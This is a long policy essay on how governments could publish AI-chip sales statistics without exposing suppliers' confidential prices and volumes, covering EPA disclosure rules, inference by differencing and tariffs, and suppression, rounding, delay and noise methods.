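Suppliers of industrial greenhouse gases are a closer match, because they report annually and there are few of them. EPA's *Subpart OO*, part of the Environmental Protection Agency's greenhouse gas reporting program, covers producers of fluorinated gases and nitrous oxide, among others. In EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2014), the agency proposed four conditions for publishing a national or regional total. The version it adopted, set out in EPA's *Confidential Business Information for GHG Reporting*, raised the minimum number of suppliers from three to four:

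- at least four separate facilities or suppliers with no common owner or operator must contribute
- no single owner or operator may contribute more than x percent
- no two may contribute more than y percent
- nobody may be able to work out a confidential figure by combining the total with other available data

EPA keeps x and y secret, and its 2014 notice explains the risk of disclosing them. Suppose x were public and set at 80, and the agency withheld this year's total in the invented example because A had 82 percent. If it published next year's total, competitors would know that A's share had fallen to 80 percent or less, and they could estimate A's sales from the total. If x were secret, they might still suspect that A's share had fallen, but they wouldn't know how far.

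These conditions address most of the weaknesses of the simpler rules. The limit on two owners fixes the weakness in the 3/60 rule, and the ownership condition prevents one company's subsidiaries from counting as separate companies. In EPA's example, five facilities report a figure but one company owns all or part of four of them, so the agency would not publish the total. The last condition is the hardest to apply because officials have to consider everything a competitor might already know, which a percentage limit can't account for.

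The invented market has exactly four independent suppliers, so it meets the first condition. It would almost certainly fail the others, because A has 82 percent of the total, A and B together have 93 percent, and B can closely estimate A's figure. If C and D merged, the total would also fail the first condition, even though B could estimate A's figure no better than before. The minimum of four suppliers therefore adds little for chips when the other conditions also apply.

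EPA also proposed to publish some totals for individual companies. It would combine a supplier's gases into one figure, in carbon dioxide equivalent, if the supplier sold at least two products and none made up more than z percent of its total. This would hide how much of each gas the company sold, but not the size of its business. A government could do the same with H100-equivalents, publishing the combined computing power of the chips A sold but not how many of each. Chip suppliers would probably resist disclosing their overall volume.

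Before releasing a new total, the agency planned to notify each affected company and give it at least ten days to go to court. Copying this would be easy with four suppliers and would partly make up for keeping x and y secret.

The reporting program may not last. In September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 categories, including suppliers (EPA, 2026). In February 2026, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (EPA, 2026) moved the deadline for 2025 reports to October 30 and left the rest of the proposal for later. EPA's reasons for the proposed cuts don't make its publication rules less useful as a model.

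### Applying the rules to AI chip sales

The estimates of real market shares given earlier are good enough for a rough test. In this table, "others" means everyone except the two largest suppliers:

| Total to publish | Largest | Second | Others | Others as a share of the largest | Threshold of 3 | Dominance (n = 2, k = 85) | p-percent (p = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chip shipments, 2026 | 49% | 22% | 29% | 59% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
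| World computing power shipped, late 2025 | 65.5% | About 22% | About 13% | About 19% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Revenue of Nvidia, AMD and Intel, late 2025 | 86% | At least 7% | At most 7% | At most 8% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Invented market | 82% | 11% | 7% | 8.5% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The threshold rule is too weak to use alone, because it would let a government publish all four totals, including the two that give the largest supplier away. For computing power, the dominance rule would withhold the total, but the p-percent rule would allow it because Google could estimate Nvidia's shipments only to within about 19 percent. If Google could also guess the smaller suppliers' shipments to within a third, its error would shrink to about 6 percent, and the pq rule would withhold the total too. USDA's two limits would also give different results for this total, since Nvidia's 65.5 percent is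 above 60 but below 70.

World chip shipments pass every test in the table, despite the concentrated market, because Google, Amazon and Huawei ship so many chips of their own. But Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centers, so a form that covered only sales to other companies might leave most of those chips out. An American survey might also not cover Huawei. The total would then be much more like the revenue of Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which fails. A ministry that wants a publishable total should ask about chips that companies make for themselves as well as those they sell.

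The agency would also have to test each measure separately. Suppose A's chips cost twice as much as everyone else's. At p = 5, the invented total passes when the agency counts chips. When it adds up revenue instead, A's share rises to 90 percent, and C and D together earn only 4.3 percent as much as A, so the total fails.

*Technical Notes*, an appendix to the committee's report, covers figures that aren't simple totals. For an average price weighted by volume, it recommends testing the volume. If the invented market's total fails the test, its average price fails too. An agency must also withhold the change between two years if it withheld the total for either one. Otherwise, a reader who knew that sales had grown by 200,000 chips to 1,200,000 could work out the earlier year's total of 1,000,000.

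Dividing the total into smaller parts doesn't solve the problem. The committee's report cites a mathematical result by the statistician Lawrence Cox that if every separate part of a total passes the dominance rule, the total passes too, and that the same holds for the p-percent rule. Since the invented total fails at p = 10, at least one part must fail however the ministry divides it, whether by quarter, region or type of buyer. The ministry could publish the parts that pass, but to publish anything about the whole market it would have to combine the figures with others or alter them.

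## How outsiders work back to prices and volumes

A total that passes an agency's confidentiality tests can still reveal a supplier's prices or volumes when readers combine it with other figures. They can divide the value of sales by the number of chips, subtract last month's total from this month's, or compare a total with company accounts. Analysts already do all of this for the chip market.

### Dividing value by volume

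Suppose the government in the invented market publishes the value of chip sales as well as the number sold:

| Supplier (invented) | Chips sold | Average price | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 820,000 | $32,000 | $26.24 billion |
| B | 110,000 | $20,000 | $2.20 billion |
| C | 45,000 | $22,000 | $0.99 billion |
| D | 25,000 | $22,800 | $0.57 billion |
| Total | 1,000,000 | $30,000 | $30.00 billion |

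Anyone can divide the two totals and get an average of $30,000, which is about 6 percent below A's price. B can do better by removing its own sales first:

($30.0 billion − $2.2 billion) ÷ (1,000,000 − 110,000) = $27.8 billion ÷ 890,000 ≈ $31,236

That is 2.4 percent below A's price, whereas B's estimate of A's volume is 8.5 percent too high. The price estimate is more accurate because C's and D's sales inflate both the value and the volume, so the errors partly cancel. C and D account for only 7.9 percent of the 890,000 chips, and their average price is about 30 percent below A's, so they lower the estimate by 30 percent of 7.9 percent, or 2.4 percent. If every supplier charged the same price, B would get A's price exactly, however many chips C and D sold.

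Both totals pass the p-percent rule with p = 5, because B's estimates of A's volume and revenue are too high by 8.5 and 5.9 percent. But dividing the revenue estimate by the volume estimate gives B A's price to within 5 percent. An agency that wants to protect prices has to check how closely a rival could estimate the price itself.

B doesn't know how close its estimate is, but it can work out limits. If B is confident that C and D sold at most 140,000 chips between them and charged between $15,000 and $30,000 per chip, it can conclude that A's average price is between $31,236 and about $34,300. B charges $20,000, so it knows how far it could raise its price and still be cheaper than A.

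Publishing the $30,000 average without the totals would hardly protect A's price, because B could still estimate it from a rough guess at its own market share. Any guess from 9 to 13 percent gives a price between about $30,990 and $31,490, which is at most about 3 percent too low.

Rounding makes this method less precise in the real market. Huang's figures of $100 billion and 4 million Hopper chips give an average of $25,000 per chip. If he rounded to the nearest $10 billion and the nearest million chips, the true average could be anywhere from about $21,100 to $30,000. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would put the average near the top of that range.

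### Subtracting one total from another

Differencing, as statisticians call it, means subtracting one published total from another to find what separates them. Suppose D files its report late. The government publishes a provisional total of 975,000 chips worth $29.43 billion, then revises it to 1,000,000 chips worth $30.00 billion. A reader who knows that D was late can subtract to get D's 25,000 chips and $570 million, then divide to get its exact price of $22,800 per chip. Both chip totals pass at p = 5, but the difference between them has only one contributor.

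Two government offices can cause the same problem even if neither makes a mistake in its own table. If the trade ministry counts all chips and the energy ministry counts only those rated above 700 watts, which D doesn't make, the difference between their totals is again D's sales.

Totals for the latest twelve months can reveal sales for a single month. If the total rises from 1,000,000 to 1,012,000 when this April's sales replace last April's, a reader who knows that last April's sales were 70,000 can work out that this April's were 82,000. With one full year of monthly figures, perhaps from before the agency switched to twelve-month totals, a reader can work out every later month in turn. If A was the only supplier to deliver chips in one of those months, the reader has A's exact sales for that month.

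Analysts use differencing to estimate how much Google spends on its own AI chips from figures that Broadcom and Meta disclose. Google doesn't disclose how many it buys, but Broadcom, which supplies them, reported $12.2 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year. Broadcom executives said that custom AI chips accounted for roughly 65 to 70 percent of its AI semiconductor revenue, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Google and Meta were the two main customers, and Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Epoch AI subtracted Meta's spending and concluded that Google had spent roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion.

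Subtracting known contracts from a total gives a reliable remainder only if the reader knows what the total includes. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Reuters report, a draft prospectus for Anthropic's share offering listed commitments to spend at least $518 billion on computing over about ten years. The total includes $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion for leases of Broadcom equipment, which leaves about $104 billion. If it also includes the full value of a deal with xAI, up to $84.5 billion, only about $20 billion remains for AMD and any others. But Anthropic can leave the xAI deal with 90 days' notice, so the total may not include it, and $20 billion could be far too low.

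### Levies and export caps

Published tax receipts can reveal a total that statisticians have withheld. Suppose the invented country taxes suppliers at 2 percent of their chip sales, and its treasury reports receipts of $600 million. Dividing by 0.02 gives total sales of $30 billion. Treasury accountants don't normally check whether their figures reveal confidential data, so the statisticians would have to notice the problem and warn them.

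The United States has twice attached a charge to sales of AI chips to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from two chips designed for that market. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials had not published a regulation requiring the payment and that it had not yet shipped any chips under the new licenses, so there were no payments from Nvidia that anyone could use to calculate its sales.

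For the H200 and similar chips, the government set the rate at 25 percent and made it an import tariff in January 2026. A tariff works because the January licensing rule in the Federal Register requires a laboratory to test the chips in the United States before they go to China. Chips from Taiwan therefore enter the United States first, where customs officers can collect the tariff. Chips for American data centers are exempt, so most of the revenue should come from chips bound for China.

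The Treasury's monthly statement combines all customs duties in one figure, so outsiders can't tell how much came from the chip tariff. If the statement listed that tariff separately, they could estimate how many chips were sold. IFP's think tank report *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) gives a reported price of about $27,000 for an H200 sold to Chinese buyers. At that price, the 25% tariff would be $6,750 per chip, and receipts of $67.5 million would imply sales of 10,000 chips. If importers declared a value of only $20,000 per chip, the same receipts would imply sales of 13,500.

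Outsiders can make a similar calculation from the 50 percent cap in the January rule. IFP used public sales data to estimate that the cap would allow exports of between 787,000 and 1 million H200s, which implies that US customers had received between about 1.57 million and 2 million. A reader who knows the number of approved exports can work back to US volumes. In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips for Chinese companies. If the department kept each chip's approvals within its cap, US customers must have received at least 1,758,000 of the two chips combined.

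If nearly all the approvals were for H200s, this rules out roughly the bottom two-fifths of the range that IFP's estimate implies. US customers may have bought more H200s since IFP's March estimate, but probably not many. By IFP's count, combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The 1,758,000 is only a minimum, because the department may have approved far fewer chips than the cap allows.

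### Lists of large models

A public list of models above a compute threshold reveals the minimum compute used to train each one. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models that pose systemic risk, and most will probably qualify because their training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training such a model in 100 days at 40 percent utilization takes at least 2,900 H100s. This reveals little about a large developer, since any large developer has many more. The minimum isn't certain, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model capable enough.

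Publishing a second threshold lets outsiders narrow their estimates. If a government listed every model above 10²⁵ operations and separately listed those above 10²⁶, a model on only the first list would fall between the two. Under the same assumptions, its developer would have used between 2,900 and 29,000 H100s.

Anthropic disclosed an upper limit of 10²⁶ operations for most of its 2026 Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

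Outsiders began using the new limit within a day. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing that the Opus 4 models had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is at least three times too many if Anthropic's limit applies to them. Nesov then lowered an estimate of the hardware from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, and an estimate of the parameters the model uses for each token from 650 billion to 450 billion. Anthropic had disclosed neither figure. The new guesses may also be wrong, because Anthropic didn't specify which models were below the limit.

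Outsiders may make such overestimates partly because they can see what a developer spends on computing but not how it uses the chips. According to the draft prospectus, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025. IFP reports that the median on-demand rent for an H200 was between $3.20 and $4.00 an hour at the ends of 2024 and 2025. At $4.00 an hour, Anthropic's spending would have rented about 209,000 H200s for the year. In 100 days at 40 percent utilization, those chips could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic also needs computing power to serve customers and run experiments, so someone who attributed most of its computing power to one training run would greatly overestimate the size of that run.

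### What is already public

Company accounts are the best source on total sales. Nvidia reported $111 billion in revenue from AI computing products in the three quarters to October 2025. Epoch AI splits such revenue among chip generations using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, then divides each part by an estimated price to estimate how many chips were sold. For the GB200, the form in which Nvidia mostly sells its B200 chips, Epoch AI assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip.

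AMD's AI chip sales are harder to estimate because its accounts combine them with sales of ordinary server processors. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts with AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and estimates how much came from each chip model.

Epoch AI also has to estimate the price of Google's chips. It adds Broadcom's profit to the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and assembly. At a gross margin of 60 percent, the cost is 40 percent of the price, so a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500.

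Outsiders can check these estimates against manufacturers' accounts. Epoch AI uses packaging capacity, memory makers' disclosures and TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process to estimate how many components were available. An estimate of chip sales that requires more memory than the industry produced must be too high.

Customs records cover less of the trade but can identify individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Southeast Asian trade data to trace 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. This is close to the reported price of one server with eight Hopper chips, but the average alone doesn't establish that each shipment was a single server.

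C4ADS also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian importer that brought in $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. That is about 1.5 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue over roughly the same period. If it all went to chips at $25,000 to $40,000 each, that sum would have bought 115,000 to 184,000 of them. Another country's trade records can therefore reveal part of a customer list that Nvidia keeps secret.

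Public tenders can reveal the buyer, the chip and the quantity. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reviewed contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi, or about $1.7 million. One state-owned institute bought four Nvidia A100s. The average of roughly $30,000 per chip is not a reliable price for any model, because the total covers different chips and buyers often bought them as part of larger orders.

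C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the available documents mentioned explicitly. Its records are useful for finding particular buyers and routes, but analysts can't scale them up to a national total without knowing what share of the trade they cover.

A large public purchase can reveal more about price. You et al. estimated AMD's price for its MI300A chip at $6,000 to $7,500 from the cost of El Capitan, a US government supercomputer with about 44,500 of the chips. A supplier that sells to a government may therefore have to accept that other customers will learn roughly what it charged.

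Outsiders can use power data to help estimate how many chips are at a site. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data center draws twice the rated power of its chips, so a 50-megawatt site could hold 25,000 chips rated at 1 kilowatt each, or nearly 36,000 H100s, which are rated at 700 watts. A reader who doesn't know which chips are inside could be wrong by 40 percent, and the site may also be partly empty.

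Congress may add to this public record. Two senators from each party introduced the AUDIT AI Act on November 19, 2026. The bill would require public companies outside finance to identify the joint ventures, special-purpose companies and major debt arrangements that finance their AI spending, according to *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (Faisal, 2026). Companies with significant exposure to AI would also have to describe risks such as dependence on a few compute providers. If the bill becomes law, the Securities and Exchange Commission would have 180 days to write the rules.

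The bill is meant to protect investors, who have good reason to want this information, but it could also make it easier to work out prices and volumes from official chip statistics. Suppose a customer in the invented market sets up a separate company to buy 50,000 chips from A. If that company's filings show a purchase of $1.6 billion and the customer has announced the number of chips, anyone can calculate that A charged $32,000 per chip.

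New disclosures can also make old tables less safe. If C later published its own sales, B could also subtract C's chips and revenue from the government's totals, which would cut the error in its estimate of A's price from 2.4 percent to less than 1 percent. The agency could not take back the totals, so before publishing them it should consider what suppliers and customers are likely to disclose in the next few years.

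### How accurate the estimates are

Companies occasionally disclose a figure that outsiders had already estimated:

| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, outside China, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, outside China, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

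Only the Trainium2 estimate came before the company's own figure. Epoch AI already knew Nvidia's totals and raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of them, so the close match for Hopper is weak evidence that the method works. Nvidia also reports detailed revenue, and its executives often discuss which chips are selling, while Amazon reveals much less about Trainium2, one of its own AI chips. Epoch AI published its first Trainium2 estimate in January 2026, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million chips. Amazon disclosed a much lower figure the following month.

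Epoch AI used satellite data and company statements to estimate that two data-center sites serving Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It assumed that these were about half of all the Trainium2 chips in use, which implied a total of about 2.6 million. It later estimated that the sites held only about 1 million, which would be nearly three-quarters of Amazon's total. The wrong share contributed more to the error in the total than the wrong count did. You and colleagues had considered a Morgan Stanley forecast of 1.1 million to 1.4 million chips for 2025, based on TSMC's packaging capacity, but thought it looked too low. The forecast turned out to be much closer than the original estimate.

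Refining a model doesn't necessarily fix errors like this. Revising the model for Google's chips changed the estimated number by only about 5 percent, according to Epoch AI, while one bad assumption about Amazon made an estimate 1.8 times too high. Outside estimates are becoming more frequent. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included an estimate that Broadcom had shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter, about 65 percent more than in the second.

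### Do inferable figures need protection?

One can reasonably argue against withholding figures that analysts can already estimate, because the public loses an official number while large competitors can pay for research or do their own. Withholding a figure that the supplier has already published accomplishes nothing.

The argument is much weaker when outsiders have only an estimate. Before Amazon's disclosure, a competitor who trusted the published range would have believed Amazon had at least 2 million Trainium2 chips. An official count would have corrected that mistake. Anthropic's statement shows the same problem for training compute. If public estimates have typically been too high, the exact figures are worth protecting even though outsiders often publish guesses.

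Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the company's training compute figures would hurt it competitively but said the issue had become too important to keep them secret, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He thinks regulators should know that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models. This is a better argument for disclosure than the claim that competitors already know the figures, because it identifies a public benefit to weigh against the competitive harm.

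Outsiders also find some figures much harder to infer than others. IFP could estimate how many H200s the cap would allow, and found strong evidence that making more of them for China would take manufacturing capacity away from US customers. But it could not tell whether exporting the H200s already in Nvidia's stock would take chips from US customers who wanted them. That depends partly on whether any US customer would pay $27,000, and large buyers negotiate private discounts. IFP therefore recommended that the Bureau ask license applicants for prices and orders in confidence. An agency could reasonably publish a rough national volume while keeping customer prices secret.

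The agency should compare what a rival could work out before and after publication. Suppose analysts put A's price in the invented market between $28,000 and $36,000. With the official totals and its assumptions about C and D, B can narrow this to between $31,236 and about $34,300. Publication would shrink the range by more than 60 percent, so A has a good case for secrecy even though its approximate price was already public. If the totals narrowed the range by only a few hundred dollars, A's case would be weak, and the agency should probably publish them.

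## Changing a table so that it can be published

At p = 10, the invented market's total of 1,000,000 AI chips fails the p-percent rule, because C and D together sell too few chips to stop B from estimating A's sales to within 10%. Instead of publishing the total as it is, the ministry can combine it with other figures, withhold it, make it less precise, delay it, add random errors to it or ask A for permission to publish it. *A Unified Mathematical Programming Framework for different Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods* (Salazar-González, 2002) treats several of these methods as versions of one problem, which is to lose as little information as possible while leaving readers uncertain enough about each confidential figure.

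### Merging categories

Suppose the ministry also collects sales figures for ordinary server processors. Two companies make them. E sells 300,000 and F sells 250,000. The ministry publishes a combined total of 1,550,000 for both categories.

A and E are now the two largest contributors. The others together sell 430,000, which is 52 percent of A's sales, so the merged total easily passes at p = 10. E could estimate A's sales only to within 52 percent, and B's estimate would be 76 percent too high.

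The drawback is that more than a third of the published figure comes from sales of processors other than AI chips. If sales of AI chips fell by 100,000 and sales of the other processors rose by 100,000, the total wouldn't change.

Merging can also protect one measure and not another. If other processors cost $1,000 each, they add only $0.55 billion to the $30 billion of AI chip sales. The suppliers other than A and B then have combined revenue of $2.11 billion, which is 8 percent of A's $26.24 billion, so the merged revenue total still fails at p = 10. The ministry would have to find a category to merge whose suppliers are large in dollars as well as in chips. Merging regions or quarters of the AI chip market wouldn't help if A dominates all of them.

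### Withholding figures

Statistical agencies more often leave the unsafe figure blank. But a blank is useless if readers can fill it in by subtraction:

| Line (invented) | True figure | Unsafe version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1,000,000 | Withheld | Withheld |
| Other processors | 550,000 | 550,000 | Withheld |
| All processors | 1,550,000 | 1,550,000 | 1,550,000 |

In the unsafe version, anyone can subtract 550,000 from 1,550,000 to find the withheld figure. The ministry must therefore withhold the 550,000 too, a step statisticians call complementary suppression. It would have to withhold that figure anyway, because E and F are the only contributors to it and each could subtract its own sales to find the other's.

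In a longer table, the agency can choose which extra figure to withhold. Suppose the table lists AI chips next to 3,000,000 memory chips and 80,000 networking chips, both from dozens of makers, with a total of 4,080,000. Withholding either the memory or the networking figure would stop readers from calculating the exact number of AI chips by subtraction, so the agency has to check what range they could still deduce.

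*Magnitude tabular data* gives a formula for how far above the true total the top of that range must be:

(p/100) × x₁ − (T − x₁ − x₂) = 82,000 − 70,000 = 12,000

Readers must therefore be unable to rule out a total of 1,012,000. If B subtracted its own 110,000 from that total, it would estimate A's sales at 902,000, exactly 10 percent more than A sold.

If the agency withholds networking chips, readers can work out that the two withheld figures add up to 1,080,000. AI chip sales could be anything up to that total, so the choice passes. But it would fail if a reader already knew that at least 70,000 networking chips had been sold, because that reader could lower the limit to 1,010,000. Withholding memory chips instead would be safer, because a reader would have to know sales of 3,000,000 chips to within 12,000 for that choice to fail. However, the public would lose a much more important number.

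Software can make this choice for large tables if the agency gives each figure a weight that reflects how important it is to keep. Equal weights minimize the number of blanks but often remove the largest figures. Agencies can instead weight each figure by its size, or by the square root of its size to give size less influence. The method makes a large difference. In the handbook's test on an artificial table of 148,140 cells, one program removed 16 percent of the cells as complementary suppressions, and these held 23 percent of the value. Another removed 11 percent of the cells, which held only 4 percent of the value.

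Checking the table by eye isn't enough. Statistics Denmark's *SDC Tabular data, methods* has an example in which every row and column with a blank has at least two:

| Instruments sold | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harps | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | 89 | 230 |
| Organs | Withheld | 124 | Withheld | 31 | 250 |
| Pianos | 92 | Withheld | 59 | Withheld | 336 |
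| Other | 800 | Withheld | 651 | Withheld | 3,127 |
| Total | 1,021 | 1,262 | 770 | 890 | 3,943 |

The rows show that the five missing harp and organ figures add up to 141 + 95 = 236. The columns for regions 1 and 3 show that four of those five add up to 129 + 60 = 189. The fifth, harps in region 2, must be 236 − 189 = 47.

A company can also use its own sales to work out another company's. If A were the only maker of AI chips and E the only maker of other processors, each could subtract its own sales from the total of 1,550,000 to find the other's, even if the table left both lines blank.

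A figure left blank in one table has to be left blank in every other table that contains it, including later editions. For monthly and quarterly series, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology suggests designing one pattern of blanks from the previous year's data, checking it, and reusing it. This would suit AI chips, since A is unlikely to lose its lead from one month to the next. The agency would have to recheck the pattern when a supplier entered the market or two suppliers merged.

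### Ranges and rounding

A range gives readers more information than a blank. If the ministry announced that sales were between 800,000 and 1,600,000, B could conclude only that A sold at most 1,490,000, which is 82 percent above the true figure.

An agency that publishes a range instead of a total should choose the range's boundaries before it sees the figures. If it always published the true total plus or minus 20 percent, readers could find the total by taking the midpoint. Fixed boundaries can also reveal a figure when the total crosses one. If sales move from the range below 800,000 to the one above it, and readers know that the market grew only slightly, they can infer that both totals were close to 800,000.

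*Magnitude tabular data* describes a method that publishes the exact range readers could have deduced from a table with blanks. Statistical agencies have not adopted it, partly because they think most users prefer actual figures and partly because it tends to affect more cells than ordinary suppression. Neither objection seems very strong for a market with one important total. Planners can use a range to decide whether a country needs one new power station or five.

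Rounding gives readers a narrower range. If the ministry rounds to the nearest 100,000, a published total of 1,000,000 means true sales were between 950,000 and 1,050,000. The upper limit is above 1,012,000, so the total would be safe by the handbook's formula. But B's best single guess would be 890,000, the same as without rounding. The protection also depends on luck, because a true total of 1,045,000 would be only 5,000 below the upper limit. Rounding to the nearest 500,000 would protect A better, but the published totals would not show growth from 1,000,000 to 1,200,000.

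Rounding each figure separately can produce a table that doesn't add up. If two regions each have sales of 240,000, their figures would round to 200,000, while their total of 480,000 would round to 500,000. Controlled rounding solves this by rounding one region's figure up to 300,000.

### Index numbers

The ministry could publish an index instead of the total, with the first year's sales set to 100. If sales rose from 1,000,000 to 1,205,000 the next year, it would publish 120.5. Readers would learn how fast the market grew but not its size.

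This protects the size only until someone learns the total for one year. If a minister mentioned the first year's total in a speech, readers could calculate the totals for all the other years.

An index also reveals much about a dominant supplier's growth. The rise to 120.5 could have come from supplier A growing by 25 percent while everyone else sold the same as before. In that case, a competitor who assumed that A had grown as fast as the index would be only 4.5 percentage points off. A price index has the same problem. Supplier A has 87 percent of the invented market's revenue, so if it alone cut its prices by 10 percent, an index weighted by revenue would fall by 8.7 percent. Giving all four suppliers equal weight would hide A's price changes better, but the index would no longer measure what buyers pay.

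The handbook argues that tables of ratios and indexes usually don't need the protection that tables of totals do, because their figures can't be added to give a total. It makes an exception when outsiders can estimate the denominator closely. That exception probably covers average chip prices, since analysts already estimate how many chips each supplier sells.

### Delay and the tractor case

If the table is published later, B can still do the same calculation, but it can do less with the result. For example, B could not use a year-old total to react to a price cut that A made last month.

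Competition authorities have had to decide how old such figures should be. According to the European Commission's *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992), eight tractor manufacturers and importers had shared sales figures through a trade association since at least 1975. The figures came from forms that dealers filed with the British government to register tractors. Members could look up each other's sales by model and postcode sector, and follow national sales daily. Four of the companies had about 80 percent of a market of 20,000 tractors a year.

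The Commission ruled that this exchange broke European competition law because it discouraged quiet price cuts like B's in the earlier example. The members had shared exact sales volumes but not prices. The volumes were more valuable because they were harder to get, whereas anyone could find out prices by telephone.

The Commission allowed the companies to keep sharing two kinds of figures:

- industry totals, as long as each covered at least 10 tractors
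- each company's sales, once a year, when the figures were a year old

John Deere challenged the decision and lost twice, the second time at the European Court of Justice in *John Deere Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1998).

The minimum of 10 tractors would be useless for AI chips because it counts products instead of companies, and a single chip order can be for thousands of units. Even for tractors, it would allow publication of a total made up of ten sales by one manufacturer.

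The one-year delay is more useful, although the Commission chose it for a market with flat or falling sales, where last year's figures are a good guide to this year's. AI chip sales grow quickly and new designs replace old ones, so year-old volumes should be less revealing. Prices may stay sensitive for longer if they come from contracts still in force. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors set no fixed age, but suggest that information can count as historical once its age is several times the length of the industry's usual pricing cycle or contract.

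The evidence in the tractor case was mostly theoretical. The Commission admitted that it could not prove how market shares would have differed without the exchange, and it relied on the structure of the market and the detail of the data. One of its arguments still matters to governments. When the companies pointed out that their data came from a government department, the Commission replied that a public authority that gives an industry each company's sales may itself face allegations of breaking European law. An EU ministry that published monthly sales for each chip supplier could therefore face similar allegations.

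American law is less settled. Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) explains that in 2023 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew a policy that had protected some exchanges of information between competitors. The policy had required that the data be more than three months old and come from at least five contributors, with none accounting for more than 25 percent of any statistic. The two agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They had not released a draft replacement when they asked for public comments in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026).

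The most detailed current guide to making a table publishable is a settlement with Agri Stats, which collected data from competing meat processors and sold them reports. The complaint in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (Federal Register, 2026) alleges that Agri Stats's weekly chicken reports covered the previous week's prices and that processors used such reports to find products they could charge more for. An executive at one pork company summed up Agri Stats's advice as "Just raise your price." Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to restaurants and grocery stores.

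A court gave the Agri Stats settlement final approval in September (Clough, 2026, *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*). The settlement requires data to be generally at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days for some production data. Each statistic needs at least three contributors, and generally no contributor may provide more than 70 percent of the data in a report. Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* (2026) adds that Agri Stats may not reveal who contributed, how they rank, or how many contributed to a particular figure. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, requires any nonpublic data used to train the company's models to be at least 12 months old.

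These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them, and the Justice Department has argued in other cases that combining data isn't a defense in itself. Official statistics also differ because buyers can read them too. But the settlements are a reasonable guide to what regulators worry about. A yearly chip total published 12 months late would meet all the settlements' age limits, though A's 82 percent would still exceed the Agri Stats limit. The total would also arrive too late to help a ministry respond to a shortage.

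### Adding noise to the reports

An agency can also add random errors, or noise, to the data. With multiplicative noise, it multiplies each supplier's report by a secret random number before adding them up. The numbers might be between 0.88 and 0.92 or between 1.08 and 1.12, so that every report changes by at least 8 percent:

| Supplier (invented) | True sales | Secret multiplier | Figure used |
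|---|---|---|---|
| A | 820,000 | 1.09 | 893,800 |
| B | 110,000 | 0.92 | 101,200 |
| C | 45,000 | 1.11 | 49,950 |
| D | 25,000 | 0.90 | 22,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1,067,450 |

B subtracts its true sales of 110,000 and gets 957,450, which is 17 percent too high. If A's multiplier had been 0.91, the published total would have been 919,850 and B's estimate would have been 809,850, only 1 percent too low. The noise would have made the estimate more accurate by chance, but B wouldn't know that. Even if B knew the range of the multipliers and assumed that C and D sold at most 140,000 chips, it could conclude only that A had sold between about 571,000 and 935,000. Without noise, the same assumption gives a range of 750,000 to 890,000.

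The published total is nearly 7 percent too high, mostly because of A's multiplier. If the same million chips came from 400 suppliers of equal size, the errors would largely cancel and the total would typically be off by about 0.5 percent. Noise therefore works best for large tables in which only a few figures are unsafe. The US Census Bureau has used it for its annual County Business Patterns tables, which report businesses, jobs and payroll by county.

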